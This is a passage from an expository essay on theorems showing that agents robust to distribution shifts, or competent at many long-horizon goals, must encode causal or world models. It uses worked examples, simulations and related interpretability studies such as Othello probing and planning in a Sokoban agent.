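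Researchers already knew the converse, that anyone with a causal model can use it to work out a good policy for changed conditions. They had also studied what causal knowledge is needed to carry conclusions from one population to another, a problem called transportability. But they considered learners whose only assumptions concerned the causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that studying such learners can't show that causal knowledge is necessary, because these learners have nothing else to work with.

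### The decision task and the shifts

The theorems concern an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility. The utility depends on the decision and on the state of the environment, which is a set of variables connected by a causal graph. The agent observes some of these variables, possibly only a few, before deciding.

Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions:

- *The decision does not affect the environment.* It influences the utility directly, but not by changing any other variable that matters to the utility. Predicting tomorrow's weather fits this description because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Driving a car does not, because steering changes where the car is.
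- *The best policy depends on the environment.* If one policy were best however the environment behaved, an agent could follow it and be perfectly robust without knowing anything.

Shifts are modelled as *local interventions*, which replace the value $v$ that a variable would have had with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on any other variable. For example, a local intervention can fix a thermometer at 20 degrees, add two degrees to every reading, or swap a device's "on" and "off". Rules that refer to other variables, such as "make $Y$ follow $X$", are not allowed, because they make sense only if $Y$ is not a cause of $X$. An agent that could handle such a rule would already have been told something about the causal graph.

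A *mixture* of local interventions carries out each one with some probability. Adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture, since it adds a different amount each time.

The agent learns which shift has occurred, but it can't practise under the new conditions before it chooses a policy.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about a perfect agent, one with an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the utility's *ancestors*, the variables that influence the utility directly or through other variables.

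The words "almost all" exclude environments whose parameters happen to balance exactly. Suppose $X$ affects only how widely $Y$ varies around zero, and the utility is the decision plus $Y$. Changing $X$ then changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so the agent has no reason to know about $X$. An environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being like this.

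Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. Suppose that under every shift $\sigma$ the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ comes within $\delta$ of the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

The policies then determine an approximate causal model. Its graph may lack some weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. When the regret $\delta$ is small, the largest possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and there is no error when the regret is zero.

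Theorem 3 is the converse. With the true causal model, one can calculate an optimal policy for any known shift and any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, by at most $\epsilon$, regret grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

For these tasks, then, having low-regret policies for all local shifts amounts to having an approximate causal model. This is surprising because choosing well only requires comparing the utilities of the available options. One would not expect the choices to reveal how hidden variables influence one another, but they do. And because Theorem 3 applies to any utility, an agent that is robust for one goal has the information it would need to pursue other goals in the same environment. (Whether it uses the model when it decides is a separate question, as is whether it can answer questions on the top rung of Pearl's ladder.)

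### How an agent's guesses reveal a causal model

The method behind the proof is simple enough to work through by hand, here with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp in another room is lit, earning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The lamp has an unreliable switch, with $X = 1$ meaning that the switch is up and $Y = 1$ that the lamp is lit. An experimenter can set the switch and can unplug the lamp, which forces $Y$ to 0. She observes only the agent's guesses, not whether the lamp is lit. The agent sees neither the switch nor the lamp, but it knows which interventions she makes.

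She sets the switch to up, and the agent guesses "lit". This shows only that the lamp is lit at least half the time when the switch is up. To find out more, she tells the agent that she will also unplug the lamp with probability $q$. If the lamp would otherwise be lit with probability $p$, it is now lit with probability $(1-q)p$. A perfect agent changes its guess when this falls to one half, so

$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q)}.$$

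She raises $q$ gradually, and the guess changes from "lit" to "unlit" at $q = 0.375$. With the switch up, the lamp must therefore be lit with probability 0.8. She repeats the procedure with the switch down, and the guess changes at $q = 1/6$, which gives a probability of 0.6.

The switch therefore influences the lamp, adding 0.2 to the chance that it is lit. Correlation alone would not have produced this result. If the two usually agreed only because someone pushed the switch up whenever he saw the lamp lit, setting the switch by hand would not affect the lamp, and the agent would change its guess at the same $q$ in both cases.

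Finally, she leaves the switch alone and again threatens to unplug the lamp. The guess changes at $q = 2/7$, so the lamp is normally lit with probability 0.7. Since 0.7 is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, the switch is normally up half the time. She has now worked out the complete causal model without seeing the lamp.

The general proof begins with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards through their causes. To find the direct causes of a variable, an experimenter changes one other variable at a time, holding the rest fixed, and checks whether this moves the point at which the agent changes its decision. The proof assumes that the experimenter knows the utility function and has a list of the variables.

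She can estimate each switching point by drawing values of $q$ at random. If the agent guesses "lit" for 37.5% of them, the switching point is about 0.375.

### Imperfect agents and the simulation

An agent with some regret may change its guess too early or too late. If it can lose up to $\delta$ in expected reward, it may give either answer whenever the two answers are worth nearly the same. A switching point at $q$ then tells the experimenter only that

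$$\frac{1-\delta}{2(1-q)} \leq p \leq \frac{1+\delta}{2(1-q)}.$$

The table shows what she could conclude from the same two switching points, 0.375 and 1/6, for different amounts of regret.

| Largest possible regret | Chance of "lit", switch up | Chance of "lit", switch down | Does the switch matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.63 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.48 to 0.72 | Can't tell |

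In the last row, the ranges overlap, so the experimenter has to leave the arrow from switch to lamp out of her graph. Her caution is justified, because an agent could stay within the regret limit without knowing what the switch does. If it ignored the switch and always assumed that the lamp was lit 70% of the time when plugged in, it would never lose more than about 0.14. An agent needs to know about a causal link only if ignoring the link would push its regret above the permitted limit.

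Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden variables, one of which caused the other, and a simulated agent that chose between two decisions. Whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret, the agent chose at random. The task was to determine from the agent's decisions alone which variable was the cause.

Errors increased with regret, but apparently less than proportionally. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging for the theory because Theorem 2 guarantees accuracy only when regret is small. But the simulation had only two variables and two possible graphs, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with hundreds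 of variables.

Richens and Everitt suggest a medical use for inferring causes from an agent's decisions. Suppose doctors can cure two diseases but can't observe them directly, and a doctor prescribes a painkiller that works best for patients with one disease, moderately well for those with the other, and poorly for everyone else. An observer could work out whether one disease causes the other by curing one at a time and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

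People might be able to learn how a system nobody fully understands works by studying an AI that controls it. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the structures of proteins accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. The theorem implies that one could always extract a causal model from a robust enough controller, but the controller would have to respond well to interventions on every relevant variable, and someone would have to know what those variables were.

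### What a doctor must know to change wards

Richens and Everitt's main example of a robust agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received another treatment. Her task is to sort patients by risk, based on their symptoms and medical history. Sorting patients doesn't affect their health, so the task fits the first assumption. The earlier treatment has cured some diseases and caused some side effects, but she can't directly see which of these effects each patient has had.

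To do well under any such change, she must know roughly how each treatment affects each disease, how the diseases influence one another, and which symptoms they cause. Remembering which symptoms went with high risk on her old ward would not be enough, because a fever that used to mean a dangerous infection might now be a harmless side effect. Richens and Everitt conclude that a medical AI system would need similar causal knowledge to match her, and that better performance would require a more accurate causal model.

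The argument holds only if she has to decide well immediately. If she could experiment on each new ward, she could make some decisions at random, see what happened, and keep whatever worked. An observer could still infer the same causal model from her final policies, but she would have arrived at each ward without it.

When we hear that a system adapts well, we need to ask how much it learned after the change. Richens and Everitt state that if a learning method achieves low regret under every shift, the training data and the data from the new conditions must together be enough to identify the causal model.

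### When transfer hides a causal question

*Transfer learning* means training a system in one setting and using it in another where less data is available. Transfer can be impossible for causal reasons, even with unlimited data from the original setting. The following example uses invented numbers.

A program predicts from a person's sleep whether they are depressed. Of every 100 people at the clinic where it was trained, 30 sleep badly and are depressed, 10 sleep badly but are not depressed, 10 are depressed but sleep well, and 50 have neither problem. The program learns these proportions exactly, so it gives a bad sleeper a 75% chance of being depressed.

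A clinic next to a building site then uses the program. The noise there keeps everyone awake, and the program has information about the noise. What should it predict?

| | Bad sleep causes depression | Depression causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed at the noisy clinic | 75% | 40% |
| Best prediction for everyone | Depressed | Not depressed |
| Accuracy of the best prediction | 75% | 60% |
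| Accuracy of the opposite prediction | 25% | 40% |

Suppose sleep and depression have no common cause. If bad sleep causes depression, the noise will make more people depressed. If depression causes bad sleep, the noise won't change the depression rate, which will stay at the original 40%. Both causal graphs fit the original data perfectly, so data on another million people from the first clinic would not help the program choose between them. Richens and Everitt write that the transfer problem "contains a hidden causal discovery problem".

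More information can solve this problem. Suppose a third clinic successfully treats everyone's depression but records only how they sleep. If depression causes bad sleep, the share of bad sleepers there should fall from 40% to about 17%, the rate among people at the first clinic who were not depressed. If bad sleep causes depression, the share should stay at 40%. The program could therefore find the causal direction without records of who was depressed there. Without such data, it would need an experiment or a further assumption, for example about the mathematical form of the relationship between cause and effect.

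Richens and Everitt suggest using this connection more generally. Researchers already know many conditions under which data can't reveal a causal graph, and each of these also limits what transfer learning can achieve. But the limits apply only when a system has to handle the shifts in question. If the program moved to another quiet clinic with similar patients, it could still rely on the correlation between sleep and depression.

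A system that can retrain could manage without a causal model, but having one may save it time and data. Suppose bad sleep does cause depression, and the noise keeps only some people awake. A program that stores the rate of bad sleep, and the rates of depression among good and bad sleepers, has to relearn only that first rate. A program that stores the rate of depression, and the rates of bad sleep among people with and without depression, has to relearn all three. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) compared two such models in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* and found that the causal one adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause.

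### Real shifts are fewer and stranger

A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the agent in these theorems as a mechanism that takes in an intervention and returns a policy. Real systems rarely receive information about the intervention. For example, a bank's fraud detector isn't notified when criminals change their methods.

Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to unknown shifts is harder. An agent that does well without being told about a shift would do equally well if told, since it could ignore the information. The theorem therefore also covers that agent, which must have a causal model.

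This argument is a good defence of the claim that robust agents need causal models, but it does not show that causal models make agents robust when nobody tells them what has changed. If someone secretly unplugs the lamp, an agent with a perfect model of the lamp and its switch will keep guessing "lit". Theorem 3 guarantees good decisions only for shifts the agent knows about. In practice, an agent also has to detect that something has changed and work out what.

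The range of shifts matters even more. The theorems require low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe. Suppose the experimenter only changes the switch and never unplugs the lamp. The lamp is lit at least 60% of the time whatever she does, so an agent that always guesses "lit" has no regret. It is robust to changes in the switch without having a model of the switch.

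Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts would still have some causal knowledge, though less. That is probably true in many cases, but the lamp example shows that such an agent can have none. A good record under a few kinds of change is therefore weak evidence that a system has a causal model. The evidence is stronger if the changes were varied and called for different decisions, because then no fixed rule could have produced the record.

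Mixtures of interventions can produce any probability distribution over a given set of variables, so the restriction to interventions excludes less than it might seem to. New variables are a bigger problem, since a doctor with an excellent causal model of the known diseases may still be helpless when a new one appears. The theorems also don't cover a change in the agent's goal, though Theorem 3 implies that an agent with a causal model could handle a new goal involving the same variables.

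They also take the variables as given, which is unrealistic for a robot that sees the world through a camera. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. The robot receives images and has to work out for itself that there are blocks with positions and speeds. Even with good data, there may be no single right answer. Two models could store the blocks in opposite orders and still make identical predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo argue that we should require a model to be correct only up to differences that don't matter for the task.

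A model can lead to false causal conclusions if it omits a common cause of two variables. Richens and Everitt avoid this by assuming that their set of variables includes all common causes, and they note that such a set always exists. That is enough for a proof, but an engineer testing a system still has to find out which variables belong in the set.

### The good regulator theorem

People had claimed for decades that successful control requires a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper's title became a popular argument that good controllers, including brains, must contain models of what they control.

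According to Richens and Everitt, "some imagination is needed" to get this lesson from the actual theorem. The theorem shows that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always does the same thing when the system is in a given state.

Such a function can be trivial. In the hospital where treatment helped both mild and severe cases, the best policy was to treat everyone. That policy is a deterministic function of the patient's condition, because it assigns the same action to every condition, but a doctor could follow it without knowing anything about the disease. The regulator here is a "model" of the system only in a very weak sense.

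Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They exclude the trivial case by assuming that the best policy depends on the environment and by requiring the agent to do well under many shifts. An agent that always did the same thing would fail under some of these shifts. These conditions make the conclusion much stronger, but they also limit it to far fewer systems. A thermostat that works well in an ordinary room but would fail if someone rebuilt the heater is a good regulator in the everyday sense. Their theorem does not imply that such a thermostat has a causal model.

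### Decisions that change the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of what we call action. A driver changes the traffic by joining it, and a factory robot changes the parts it handles. Richens and Everitt expected their first two theorems to still hold in such cases, because the assumption mainly served to simplify the proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents capable of adapting to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, even under mediation, where a decision affects the utility by changing the environment. They also provide an algorithm for extracting the model. Under certain conditions, the policies of a single robust agent are enough to recover the whole model, from which one can calculate the best policies for other agents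 in the same environment. They also apply the result to tasks in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of the environment's state.

An earlier workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out the algorithm's assumptions. One is that the agent's policies are optimal under every shift, which makes it the perfect agent of Theorem 1 rather than the imperfect one of Theorem 2. In a shorter early paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), they said they were still working on agents with some regret.

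The workshop version also relies on an assumption more closely tied to agency, that the effect of the agent's decision on the variables immediately downstream of it is known in advance. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's sprinkler example, an agent knows what month it is and decides whether to turn the sprinkler on. It is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler both make the grass wet. Under the paper's assumptions, anyone using the algorithm would already have to know how the sprinkler affects the grass, but could learn from the agent's policies how likely rain is in each month.

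Causal agency depends on what an agent's own actions cause. In Richens and Everitt's original setting, the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so the causal model describes only how other things affect one another. The workshop algorithm allows the decision to affect the environment, but it takes the most immediate effects as known and recovers the rest of the model from the agent's policies. With a factory robot, for example, someone would first have to specify how its grip moves a part, and could then infer from the robot's policies how the part's position affects the finished product.

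## What pursuing many goals over many steps requires

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model. He thought all intelligent behaviour could come from loops of perceiving and acting, with no description of the world inside the robot. Many later learning systems have seemed to support him. For example, DQN, which plays Atari games, has no part that predicts the next screen. Researchers call such systems *model-free*, and some now handle a wide range of tasks.

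*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment responds to its actions. This theorem is about agents whose goals change while the environment stays the same, whereas Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem was about agents that keep one goal while the environment changes.

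### Goals with many parts

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. For each state $s$ and action $a$, there is a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. In this setting, a world model is an approximation of all these *transition probabilities*. In computer vision, the term often means a program that generates video, as Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Modeling*. The theorem also assumes that there are at least two actions and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

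The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals chain these into a sequence or join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, which takes several steps in the right order, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

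### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door. With probability $p$ it gets through, and otherwise it stays where it is. An experimenter wants to know $p$, but she can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. She tells it to achieve either of these:

- beep, then push the door ten times, returning after each success, and get through at most $k$ times
- flash a light, then push the door ten times in the same way, and get through more than $k$ times

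The robot has to commit with its first action, before it has pushed anything. Suppose $p$ is 0.7. The chance of getting through more than six times is 65%, so when $k$ is 6 a perfect robot flashes its light. The chance of more than seven is only 38%, so when $k$ is 7 it beeps. The experimenter sees the choice change at seven out of ten and estimates that $p$ is 0.7.

Her estimate is approximate, because any $p$ between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make a perfect robot switch at the same point. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to about 0.694–0.704. She can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, and she needs to see only the robot's first action each time.

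Each push adds two subgoals, getting to the door to push it and ending up on the required side. With the opening signal, $m$ pushes make a goal of depth $2m+1$. For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives this limit for a transition with probability 0.5.

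| Failure rate | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Few agents could still achieve a tenth of what is possible at depth 5,001, as the last row assumes, but one that did would have to know the probability to within 0.03. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent acts only on its current state and goal and is less than optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every depth. Because small faults multiply, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 500 independent stages has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing them all.

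Richens and colleagues have a partial answer, because their proof doesn't use every goal. For each transition, it needs only about as many either-or goals as the depth. After the opening signal, an agent pursuing one of these goals has to do little more than return to the same door and push, so it could be good at these goals but hopeless at others.

The bound is also loose for rare events. At depth 51, a perfect agent's choices reveal a probability of 0.001 only to within about 0.006, so the agent could make the same choices if the event were impossible. Such an agent might know its everyday surroundings well and still know nothing about a rare accident.

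An agent that can pursue many goals needs less causal knowledge than one that is robust to every distribution shift. It has to know how each action changes the state as a whole, but not whether one feature of the state influences another at the same moment. The same transition probabilities fit either direction of influence, so the clinic's program could not infer from them whether bad sleep caused depression or depression caused bad sleep.

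### Why short-sighted agents need no model

Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be reached at the next step, a perfect agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability. To get into the next room in one move, the robot only needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open. It would choose the same door whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities.

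This result partly supports Brooks, since a system that deals only with the next moment can do without a model. It also explains why the ten pushes matter. They give the experimenter a series of alternatives whose odds depend on $p$ in a known way, and she can adjust $k$ until the robot switches its choice. In the earlier lamp example, the threat of unplugging the lamp with a known probability served the same purpose, so a single decision was enough.

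### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. For agents with the shortest training, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities was 0.17 at a goal depth of 10 and 0.16 at a depth of 600. For those with the longest training, it fell from 0.07 to 0.03 between the same depths. Using deeper goals did little to reduce the error when the agent had seen too little of its environment.

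Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked fairly well. This suggests that good average performance may be enough. But each agent had built a model from its random walk and used it to choose its actions, and the method then recovered the transition probabilities without inspecting that model. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but it doesn't show whether a model-free agent would encode any transition probabilities to extract.

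### Average performance and random choices

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the result for average performance. He reduces prediction to bets with two options. Suppose the left option succeeds with probability $u_L$ and the right with probability $u_R$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$. Here Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, which is

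$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max(u_L, u_R)}.$$

If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.15 makes the wrong bet 20% of the time. As a check, betting correctly 80% of the time gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 15% below the best possible rate of 0.8.

The same regret can be much weaker evidence of knowledge when the bet is closer. If the chances are 0.55 and 0.45, an agent with a regret of 0.15 could still make the wrong bet more than 80% of the time. So low regret is evidence of knowledge only if the tests include enough bets where one option is clearly better.

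For the door experiment, Nayebi assumes low regret on average over all transitions and all values of $k$. This is easier to check than a worst-case assumption, because one impossible goal no longer invalidates the guarantee. The conclusion is also weaker, since it bounds only the average error, and the agent may know some transitions well and others hardly at all. With 2,500 pushes per goal, an average regret of 0.03 and suitable constants, his theorem bounds the average error at about 0.08, ignoring a small remainder. Half of this bound comes from the regret, and longer goals alone can't remove that half.

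Nayebi's theorem also covers agents that choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents with a worst-case failure rate below one half cannot use randomness to avoid learning, even though many problems have random solutions that require less understanding than the deterministic ones. The limit is one half because the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to beep or flash, then do its best, and always have at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate on these goals would be at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. To do reliably better, it has to favour the likelier outcome, which reveals information about $p$.

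### Hidden states and memory

All this assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which real agents rarely can. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know about an environment it sees only partly, and Nayebi took up the question.

Suppose a robot comes to a junction that always looks the same. On half of its trips it has passed a red sign, and the charger is on the left with probability 0.9. On the other half it has passed a blue sign, and the charger is on the left with probability 0.1. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both kinds of trip, it must turn left with the same probability $q$ on both. It makes the wrong turn with probability $1-q$ after a red sign and $q$ after a blue one, so it is wrong half the time on average, whatever $q$ is. Its average regret is 0.44. If such junctions made up a tenth of its tests, they would add 0.044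 to its overall regret, so for an agent to have lower overall regret, its memory must hold some information about which sign it passed.

Nayebi calls this memory belief-like. In control theory, an agent's *belief state* is the probability it assigns to each hidden state given everything it has observed. His theorem requires less, only that memory distinguish two histories when they call for opposite and confident bets. A language model that rereads its whole conversation before each reply meets this condition automatically, because different histories have different transcripts. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that such a model internally condenses the transcript into a belief.

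Simple bets also don't reveal how confident an agent is. The robot will turn left whether the charger is there with probability 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore has the robot choose between betting on the charger and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.02 raises the guaranteed limit on that error to about 0.21, so the method needs a very competent agent. Each bet takes one choice, so the method can reveal an agent's knowledge of probabilities without long goals.

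Nayebi also proves that if the right bets differ between situations that look alike, such as safe and dangerous periods, a successful agent's memory must track which situation it is in. He compares this memory variable to a basic function of emotion, but he proves only that the agent needs the variable. The "armed" setting on a smoke alarm might be an equally good comparison.

### Models in pieces

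No real agent is competent at everything, so researchers have asked what follows from competence at some things. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of an *affordance*, roughly an action likely to achieve its intended result in a given situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block, but not for one across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that plans well over its affordances must have an accurate model of what those actions do, but need not have one for other actions.

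Another experiment tested language models as world models. A search program had to move coloured blocks close together on a simulated table, using a language model to predict the result of each move. With three blocks, the program never finished within ten steps when it searched over all moves. When it considered only moves that the language model had listed as possible, it finished in five steps on average, compared with two when the list was perfect. With seven blocks, the restricted search scored 0.21 and the full search −0.84, though the restricted scores varied widely over just four runs. The program could run only four simulations per search, so having fewer options may have helped as much as any improvement in the predictions.

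Lu and colleagues check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They ask the agent either-or questions about each transition and certify the transition if the answers fit its true probability. For certified transitions, they prove a much tighter bound than Richens and colleagues did, 0.67% instead of 5.31% in one comparison at depth 100. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent took nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops.

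However, the examiner must already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them. The method is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning from the agent about a system nobody understands.

Lu and colleagues also prove why some outside check is necessary. If an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good. Suppose the robot switches from flashing to beeping at three out of ten, although the door opens 70% of the time. Its choices would be excellent if the door opened 30% of the time. Someone who saw only the choices, and assumed that the robot was competent, would get the door wrong. (Richens and colleagues point out that if one assumes only that an agent acts well by its own lights, their method recovers what the agent takes the world to be like.)

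### Recoverable or used?

The main objection to all these theorems is that information can be recoverable from a policy even if the system doesn't represent or use it anywhere. The door robot could run on a table that lists the right first action for each value of $k$, with "flash" in the rows up to 6 and "beep" in the rest. The experimenter would still recover $p = 0.7$ from this robot, although the table doesn't contain the number 0.7 and the robot never predicts what will happen when it pushes.

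Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They call learning the policy "informationally equivalent" to learning the model, which is a weaker claim than the title of their paper.

According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a system of realistic size could not store a table covering all of them. It would have to compress its knowledge, and a model of the environment is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect models in very general agents, but the theorems don't address storage. Richens and colleagues also emphasise that the proof needs only a small set of goals, and a table for that set would be small. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 goals for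 each, the table would have 200,000 rows, which fits easily on an ordinary computer.

For some purposes the objection makes no difference. Whoever filled in the table had to know about the door, so if nobody can learn how some environment works, nobody can build an agent that is reliably good at many long tasks in it. This holds however the agent stores its knowledge, and it is the strongest reply to Brooks. He could still say that the finished robot contains no representation, but not that it was built without the work of learning about the world.

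The difference matters when something changes. If someone oils the hinges, a robot that calculates its choices from a single stored value of $p$ can correct all of them by updating that value, while a robot with a table would need a new entry for every affected row. We could find out which kind of robot we have by telling it about the hinges and checking whether its choices across many goals shift together. This is close to the adaptation test for agency, which a robot with a fixed table would fail.

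### Looking inside

A more direct approach is to examine a network's internal activity. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict some fact about the world from that activity. They may then edit the activity as though the fact were different and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

The best-known early example is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. The researchers could nevertheless use probes to read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When they edited the activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The edits are evidence that the network used this information, which probing alone would not have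 shown.

Richens and colleagues raise two doubts about this kind of evidence. First, researchers usually train a probe on correct answers, so it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, the probe or both. Second, consistent behaviour after an edit is a kind of robustness to interventions, so anyone who assumes it has nearly assumed a causal model. The first doubt is serious for probes alone, but a successful edit largely answers it, because a probe whose board was not in the network would be a poor guide to changing the network's moves. The second doubt applies to a proof that takes consistency as a premise, but Li and colleagues observed consistency in an experiment that could have turned out otherwise.

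A representation of the board is not a model of what each action does, and Othello is a small world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) went further by studying a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Probes revealed internal plans for where the boxes would go, and editing these plans changed what the agent did. Nobody had built a planner into the agent, so this result provides the evidence that the extraction experiments lacked.

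There are similar results for large language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a fact it had represented about the world. But a system can use many such facts without combining them into a single model of the world.

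*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is evidence that a network can predict accurately without a model of how the world works. The researchers trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the paths well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. It behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb that didn't carry over to new tasks.

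This failure does not contradict the theorems, because the network only predicted the next position rather than choosing actions, and nobody had tested it on goals that depend on forces. Nayebi points out that, in general, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will learn distinctions that its goals don't depend on. The planetary network would have needed a task at which its rules of thumb failed, such as steering a spacecraft between unfamiliar planets.

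## Whether an agent must reason about what would have happened

The theorems about robust and general agents require an agent to know what would follow from its actions or from other interventions. Moruzzi asks for more. She holds that a system is an agent only if it can reason counterfactually, and her argument has three steps:

1. An agent has to cope with situations it has never met.
2. To do this it has to reason counterfactually, because it can't try everything out.
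3. To reason counterfactually it needs a model of its environment that is stable, sparse (it leaves out most variables) and modular (it consists of parts that the agent can recombine).

If she is right, a system could satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorems without being an agent. Nayebi notes that these theorems reach only the second rung of the ladder of causation, which covers the effects of interventions but not what would have happened otherwise.

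### How Bob loses weight

Moruzzi's example is Bob, who wants to lose weight. He starts on the bottom rung, with data showing that playing basketball correlates with losing weight. He organises the data into a *frame*, a simplified picture of the variables he thinks matter. Then he joins a team to find out whether basketball makes him lose weight. When it does, he adds a causal link to his frame and drops variables that make no difference, such as stroking a cat.

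One day the court is unavailable. Moruzzi imagines an opponent who keeps putting such obstacles in Bob's way, so Bob has to look for plans that work even in bad conditions. He might try lactose-free milk, vitamin pills and yoga, and discover that a vegetarian diet or indoor exercise works. Each discovery goes into a frame. So far, Bob has learned from feedback.

On the top rung Bob gets no feedback. He can't undo the basketball to see whether he would have lost the weight anyway, so he has to work it out from what he already knows. Moruzzi suggests he might also ask whether he would lose weight if he cycled, and whether he would have avoided gaining weight if he had eaten less on his holiday in Italy. By thinking about such questions, Bob notices what basketball and cycling have in common, and he builds a *hyper-model* that contains all his frames, real and imagined. Its relationships hold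 in every frame, so he can apply it to activities he has never tried.

Moruzzi thought that some machine-learning systems were starting to work like this. One of her examples is Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, which divides what a network has learned into modules and uses attention to choose which to apply to a task. She expected hybrids of neural networks and logical reasoning to be better still.

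### A new situation or a different past

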